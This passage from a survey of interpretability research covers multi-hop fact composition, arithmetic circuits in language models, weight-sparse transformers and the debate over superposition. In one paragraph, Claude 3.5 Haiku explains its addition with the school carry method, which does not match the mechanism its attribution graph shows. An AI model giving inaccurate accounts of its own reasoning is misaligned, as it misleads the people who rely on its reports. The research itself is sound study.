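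This order fits a two-step process, but the timing at the last word fits it less well. In three of the six models, the middle result first became readable at the last word later, on average, than the final answer did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so the models may still pass the middle result to a second step, but the order in which results become readable is only weak evidence that they do. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether language models split such questions into steps or represent the combined relation as a whole.

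Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong although it could produce both facts separately. In four of the six models, the middle result appeared later on these questions than on those answered correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average shifted from about layer 9 to layer 12. The researchers suspected that a middle result such as John Lennon sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers can no longer retrieve the fact about his wife.

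They tested this with back-patching, which copies the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word and then lets the model continue. This gives the intermediate answer another pass through layers that may store the second fact. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the word. This is a generous measure, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. Even so, the models could answer many of these questions without new knowledge or training.

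### How a two-step circuit forms

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) followed a two-step circuit through training in a model small enough that they could control everything it learned. They made up 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on many two-step combinations of them. They left 5 per cent of the facts out of all the two-step training examples.

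The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to then its accuracy on unseen combinations of the other facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. This accuracy became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, an example of grokking.

Suppose that the facts are "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and the model receives "Barack", "wife" and "born in" as three tokens. The trained circuit works as follows:

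1. In the lower layers, the model looks up Barack's wife and stores "Michelle" at the position of "wife" by layer 5.
2. At the position of "born in", the lower layers keep the second relation available.
3. The upper layers bring the two together at the last position and look up "1964".

At the start of grokking, the middle result was already readable at layer 5, but replacing it had little effect on the answer. That effect grew considerably as the model learned to answer unseen combinations. So the first step formed before the second, as the pipeline picture predicts. This order makes sense because the first step is useful on its own, like the previous-token heads in models trained on ordinary text. "Barack, wife" is also a complete one-step question, and a transformer processes those two tokens the same way whatever comes next.

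Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the switch from memorisation to the two-step circuit by the number of facts each has to store. One run had about 274,000 two-step examples, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts that could appear in them. Memorising everything requires storing these examples as well as the 40,000 single facts, about 314,000 items in total. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 in total. Weight decay should then favour the circuit, much as in modular addition.

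If this is right, a higher ratio of two-step examples to single facts should speed up the switch, and it did. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 per cent on unseen combinations before it had fully fitted the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made little difference, because the storage needs of both methods grow together. The long delay is therefore not necessary. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers. They formed a stable two-step circuit without grokking when the training data had enough single facts and combinations.

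### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Even after 2 million training steps, the model never learned to combine the 5 per cent of facts that were missing from the two-step examples. It could answer a single question about each of these facts, using the copy in its lower layers. But the second step happens in the upper layers, and training did not require another copy there, so the facts were available for the first step but not for the second.

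Questions that need two facts at the same time do not have this problem. Wang, Yue and colleagues trained another model to compare two entities, for example by age. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, then compared them in the upper layers. This model did generalise to facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-step experiment and varied which of the two facts was missing from the two-step training examples. If only the first was missing, the model eventually learned to answer many of the questions. If the second was missing, its accuracy stayed near chance.

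Their explanation differs slightly. For a single question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look up a fact from an intermediate result. When the researchers trained the upper layers to look up the missing facts this way, without any two-step examples, accuracy improved substantially. They also built a looped model that sends its internal state through the same four layers twice, so both steps can use the same stored facts. This model succeeded on all the kinds of combination. Back-patching similarly sends an ordinary model's internal state through some of its layers again, but only after training.

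Experiments closer to ordinary language gave similar results. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about people and asked questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. The models failed at these questions even when they answered questions about single facts with 97 per cent accuracy. Adding examples that combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in those examples, but never about anyone else.

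General pretraining may provide this practice slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a two-step question, finding a person's birth year by way of someone born in the same year. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training text, began to do better than guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Larger models with more training data may well do better.

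The evidence for two-step composition is strongest in the small models, where researchers located the second lookup and repaired it. In Haiku, the swaps show that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on them. Dallas is also a favourable example. Ordinary text often mentions Dallas, Texas and Austin together, which gives a model many chances to learn a direct link from Dallas to Austin. It also often uses Texas as a step towards something else, which makes it useful for later layers to store facts about Texas.

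## Arithmetic in language models: several partial methods at once

Researchers have mostly found that language models add numbers using several rough methods in parallel. Most people learn to add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. If a model used this method, researchers could look for a stage corresponding to each step.

### Later years in GPT-2 small

Comparing two numbers is simpler than adding them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. The model's score was the total probability it gave the later years minus the total it gave the other years, and it averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 sentences.

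They found the circuit by path patching, with a corrupted prompt whose start year ends in 01. It consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads copy the start year to the last position. Blocks 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after it, and block 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 of those years. Block 8 affects the output mainly through the other three blocks. The score was still 72.7 per cent when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompt, but it fell to −36.6 per cent when only the circuit received it.

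Making the comparison takes several neurons in these blocks, because no single one can move the cutoff to fit the start year. Each neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activity, so it can only favour its own set of years more or less strongly. Suppose one neuron fires for start years up to 39 and raises 40 to 99, a second fires up to 59 and raises 60 to 99, and a third fires up to 79 and raises 80 to 99. If the war began in 1732, all three fire and together they raise every year from 1740. If it began in 1765, only the third fires, and the boost starts at 1780. In block 10, the ten most important neurons together produced a rough cutoff of this kind, and adding more neurons sharpened it.

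The same circuit handles some other prompts, such as a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". It is also active on some prompts where it shouldn't be. "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and "from the year 732 BC to the year 7" should both continue with a smaller number, but GPT-2 small gives a larger one. Yet on "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model uses other components and repeats 32. Whether the model uses the circuit seems to depend more on the type of sentence than on whether the next number should be larger or smaller. Hanna and colleagues place the circuit somewhere between memorisation and a general ability, and suggest that the MLP blocks could work as a lookup table.

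### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95.

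The estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but the last digit corrects it, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last digit can correct any error of less than 5 in the size path. No part of the model has to carry a one, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The last-digit path works like a memorised table, with features for particular pairs of digits. A unit that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold could not detect a sum directly. If it fired for both 1 + 4 and 3 + 2, it would also have to fire for 1 + 2 or 3 + 4, because those two pairs contain the same four inputs and so have the same combined total. A unit for a single pair avoids this problem, and later features can then combine all the pairs that give the same last digit.

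When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the reply described the school method rather than the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shapes the circuits that do the addition, so the explanation need not match the circuits.

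### A bag of heuristics

Open models give similar results at the level of single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The measure compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it is not the percentage of answers the circuit gets right.

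About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of them respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. If other neurons favour numbers ending in 8, the best candidates are 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron that responds to another range can decide between them. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern, counting a match when the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly overlapped sufficiently with those that fit the pattern.

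Each heuristic contributes only a little. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the prompts that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on prompts that did not fit the pattern. Removing neurons from all the patterns that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from other patterns.

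To test whether the model fails because it lacks a heuristic for a problem, the researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The problems with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together promoted the right answer slightly less, either because some did not fire when they should have or because their output favoured the right answer too weakly. The errors therefore seem to come from weak heuristics rather than missing ones, although the difference was small.

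In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually between step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint tested that was good at arithmetic, and step 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their role to the end provided an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced. In small networks trained on modular addition, by contrast, a general circuit replaces memorisation.

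### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached an apparently different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the residual stream at a number a is close to a fixed matrix times

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

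The first entry places the numbers along a line, and each value of T places them around a circle that repeats after T steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The researchers propose that the models add two numbers by rotation, much as small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period T | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the angle shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
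| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line can rule out 195. As in modular addition, using several circles makes neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart, because they are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100 but 36° apart on the one with period 10.

To test the helix, the researchers gave the model a problem with a different first number and patched in an approximation of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by the following amounts:

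| What they patched in | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The actual residual stream | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The stream's main directions of variation, as many as the helix uses | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

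The evidence is weakest for the rotation, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could show the helices before and after it but could not isolate the trigonometric step that combines two helices into one. Researchers dispute the same step in the small networks, where adding two points on a circle can produce much the same output as adding their angles. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation could be one method among several. For multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, the helix did worse than the main directions of variation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

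### One mechanism or two

A neuron that follows a simple rule and a neuron that reads a wave can be the same neuron. Take a wave of period 10 that peaks at 5:

cos(2π(s − 5) / 10)

A cosine wave with period 10 that peaks at 5 equals 1 for sums that end in 5 and about 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. A neuron that fires only when the wave is above 0.9 therefore fires only for sums that end in 5. If the wave instead has period 100 and peaks at 95, the neuron fires for sums from 88 to 102, and again for sums around 195. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the important neurons as straight lines and waves with the same periods as the helix that represents numbers in the model. Replacing the real inputs with these models preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

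*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) links the two accounts most directly. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP block, that the model relies on heavily for addition. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Ablating all the other neurons in the block lowered it only to 86 per cent, and the drop was mainly on sums of two large numbers.

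These neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster fires with its own period and writes to the circle with the same period. A neuron's output is like an arrow on that circle, and the arrows in a cluster add up to one that points to the answer. For 18 + 4, the period-10 cluster's combined arrow points to 2, the last digit of 22. The two neurons with period 2 separate odd from even sums, and without them the model shifts some probability to neighbouring numbers.

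Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, which the simple unit described earlier cannot do. On questions about the time, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron can be described as a heuristic that detects a pair of remainders, rather like Haiku's features for pairs of last digits, or geometrically as supplying one arrow on the circle with period 5. The trigonometric formulas for adding angles also require products of this kind, which makes rotation more plausible here but does not prove that the neurons follow those formulas. About 17 of the 28 neurons split their inputs this way on questions about hours, weekdays and months, but on plain addition all of them mixed the two numbers in both readings.

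For addition in this model, the helix and the heuristics look like two descriptions of largely the same mechanism. The helix describes how the residual stream represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons read from and write to that stream. The match is less clear elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues argue that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism, and about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic an open problem.

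### Carrying in long sums

All these experiments used numbers short enough to fit into a single token, or at most two digits. A model that writes a long sum digit by digit, starting from the left, needs to know the carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential":

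Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

If the estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, errors should be most common when Φ is close to a whole number. For example, if the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.03 too high, the model carries a one when it should carry nothing, and the digit comes out one too high. Wen and colleagues found that errors were concentrated near whole-number values of Φ. In the final layer, the model's internal states also changed gradually with Φ, and the states behind wrong answers tended to lie between the groups for neighbouring digits.

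Qwen3-4B therefore has something like a carry, but it seems to get it by estimating a size and rounding, not by working through the columns from right to left. The estimate is more like the size path in Haiku than the school method.

### Addition as a step in other tasks

These results fit the pipeline picture only in outline. The model has to move the numbers to the last position before it can combine them, and the later MLP blocks turn the result into an answer. But the model doesn't combine the numbers step by step, as in the school method. Many neurons each support answers in a particular range or with a particular remainder, and the right answer gets the most total support. Removing one group of these neurons usually makes the answer less reliable but doesn't stop the calculation, as removing a necessary stage would.

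The sum can still be one step in a longer task. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could answer by moving around that circle. When they patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from the months question into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. For months questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, this second kind of patch still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

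Haiku also uses its addition features in text that contains no explicit sum. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Features that recognise the type of expression help the model reach 27.

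In Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent of multiplications right in Python code, 75 per cent in ordinary symbols and 65 per cent in word problems. Many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. For problems the model solved in one format but not another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

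Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, the copied neurons are in the second half of the model, where the answer forms, and the successful run used the same numbers, so the patch may have carried over the finished answer. The experiment shows that the last part of the calculation works similarly in all three formats, but the original error could have arisen earlier, for example while the model was working out which numbers to multiply in a word problem.

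## Training networks to have small circuits, and the claim that ordinary ones already do

The circuits in GPT-2, Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku are often large or hard to separate from the rest of the model, and nobody trained these models to be easy to interpret. Many researchers blame superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Some have responded by training networks to have small circuits. Others argue that superposition was largely a misinterpretation, and that most neurons in ordinary networks are already fairly easy to understand.

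### Why overlapping features hide circuits

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network needs three features. It can place their directions 120° apart:

| Active feature | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that feature's row and adds the results. When only A is active, the total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a threshold at zero removes the two false signals. When A and B are both active, the total for each is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

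Neuron 1 now responds to all three features, which may be unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A weight from neuron 1 to a later neuron also carries information about all three. If a grammar circuit uses A and an arithmetic circuit uses C, the same weight can belong to both circuits and do something different in each.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to undo the overlap by learning separate features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that these tools hide complex computations that researchers only partly understand. Circuits found with them may therefore reflect the tool as well as the model.

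### Forcing most weights to zero

One hypothesis about superposition is that an ordinary dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, approximates a much larger network with few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train sparse networks directly, using small transformers similar to GPT-2 and Python code as training data. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100 per cent and falls gradually, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

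To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is one neuron or one channel (one number in a vector) that a head computes or that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. A form of mask learning selects which nodes to keep, balancing the loss on the task against the size of the circuit, and sets every other node to its average value over the training text.

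The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The simplest one closes a string with the right quotation mark. Python accepts both single and double quotes, but a string must end with the kind it began with. The model does this in two steps:

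1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive at an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the second signal. A positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one.

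The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it is a clear example of a pipeline with K- and V-composition. Its main parts also connect to the rest of the model. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes, but not all, keep a single meaning across the whole training text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel is active at every opening bracket, and an attention head averages it over all the text so far. A second head adds another closing bracket only if this average is high enough. Since the model uses an average rather than a count, it should make predictable mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. As expected, the model failed to close long nested lists properly. It also closed a flat list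 twice when an earlier comment contained an unmatched opening bracket. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so they may track brackets similarly.

The bracket circuit correctly predicted new errors, which is a harder test than reproducing right answers. But its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

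The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name occurs again, a later head matches it to this copy and retrieves the type. This circuit resembles an induction circuit and the way larger language models look up a label in their prompt.

### The price of sparsity

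Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. With a fixed number of weights, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and improves predictions. But Gao and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of the largest dense ones.

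They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's before every attention layer and MLP block. Part of the training objective was to reproduce the dense model's predictions when a run switched from one model to the other partway through.

In one test, the prompt opened a string with a double quote. The researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information as the sparse one, but they do not show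 that it computes the answer through the same steps.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in Gao and colleagues' model, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70M, another dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

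### Concentrating one circuit in an existing model

A cheaper approach starts with an ordinary model and simplifies only one behaviour. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeats four steps:

1. Score all remaining edges between components with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-scoring 30 per cent by giving them corrupted values.
3. Train a small LoRA adapter until the model's output through the remaining edges is again close to that of the original model.
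4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5 per cent. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

The training target in step 3 is the original model's full set of probabilities. If the target were only the right answer, the adapter could learn a new way to produce it through the remaining edges.

The method was tested on four tasks (indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, induction and completing Python documentation) in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unchanged model at comparable accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from training rather than better searching. Circuits shrank by a factor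 of about 18 for indirect objects and induction, 5.1 for agreement and 2.7 for documentation.

Nineteen circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of each circuit's edges. Eleven of them contained no smaller circuit that was accurate enough. The worst of the others had 12 edges, of which 3 would have been enough. In every circuit whose edges were tested in pairs, some pairs had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects.

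GPT-2 small offers a check against the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect objects:

| Circuit | Heads | Heads also among the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the unchanged model | 61 | 25 |
| Condensed | 24 | 17 |

The condensed circuit leaves out most of the heads with no known role, but it also leaves out nine heads with a known role. Three of these are backup name movers, which can be easy to miss when searching an intact model.

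It is less certain that this circuit still explains the original model. Across all tasks, the condensed circuits gave the original model's answer on a median of 96.5 per cent of test examples, and most of their edges were ones that EAP-IG had ranked highly before training. But when Senthil Kumar swapped the signal from the S-inhibition heads between prompts, the answer changed as predicted 93 per cent of the time in the condensed circuit and only 64.5 per cent in the original model. The original model seems to have other routes that the condensed circuit lacks. The edge counts also leave out the adapter and what happens inside each head or MLP block, so a circuit with three edges can still contain a lot of unexplained computation.

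### The case that neurons are already clean

The idea of superposition first came from image models, and one of the people who proposed it has since rejected it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata returns to the InceptionV1 circuit whose car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, had interpreted this as a way to store the car feature so that later layers could recover it. According to the new essay, no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was also the only example of superposition the team had found, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

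InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even worse, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition happens when a network runs out of neurons, the small versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

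The essay explains most of the remaining odd combinations as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. Almost any combination can be made to look related after the fact, so following neurons through training gives better evidence. Cammarata did this with the hardest neurons to interpret in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 and found that they had come to detect neighbouring concepts.

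The essay gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B. It counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, because they can have different jobs. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. The exact numbers depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one job, but they are far higher than those from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

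The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines another model in more detail, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It looks at whether the model's neurons are sparse, have few roles and are predictable.

To test sparsity, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. To find a neuron's roles, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

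To test how predictable the neurons were, AI agents wrote a short description of each one. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

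A neuron's outputs can also seem more coherent than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

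### Clean neurons and large circuits

A circuit can be large even when each of its neurons has a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

The number of active neurons also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Both shares are far above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues needed in their mixture-of-experts model. The number matters more than the share for tracing a circuit, because each extra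 neuron may be another node to explain.

The results on single weights in sparse models are also compatible with dense models having neurons with one clear role. The thousands of small weights on such a neuron could still be hard to explain one by one. Gao and colleagues' circuits are easy to read partly because so few connections remain.

Some circuits made of neurons do seem to be small. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that Arora and colleagues (2026) found small sets of MLP neurons that encode the intermediate steps when a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing those neurons could change the answer, much as replacing the Texas features did in Haiku.

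### How much of a group is necessary

Goodfire's essay has a similar example, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91 per cent. The comparison shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

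Yavuz tested these questions on smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to try them all.

The first experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other questions about capitals also had almost no effect, because their activity is nearly the same on every question. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about a particular capital, and a comparison with random neurons cannot show whether it does.

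The second experiment used two-step questions like the riddle, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "France". If the model then preferred "France" to "Paris", the answer had flipped:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
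| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Neurons needed to flip *The Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The selected groups were usually larger than necessary, and on many questions two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. There was already evidence that circuits are not unique, and this result extends it to groups of neurons in ordinary language models.

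However, separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and copying each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. Any five neurons then flip the answer, so two sets can each flip it without sharing a neuron. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, so any two sets must share some. The real effects were also roughly additive, and separate subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead, though Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. A simple sum of many small contributions would produce this pattern without any spare circuit.

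Part of the effect also comes from disrupting the neurons' normal activity. Copying in activity from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the right answer's lead, even though that activity does not point to the intermediate answer. The groups of neurons worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons recur across examples of a task. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and the models in this experiment were far smaller than Qwen3-32B.

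### A shift in laboratories' priorities

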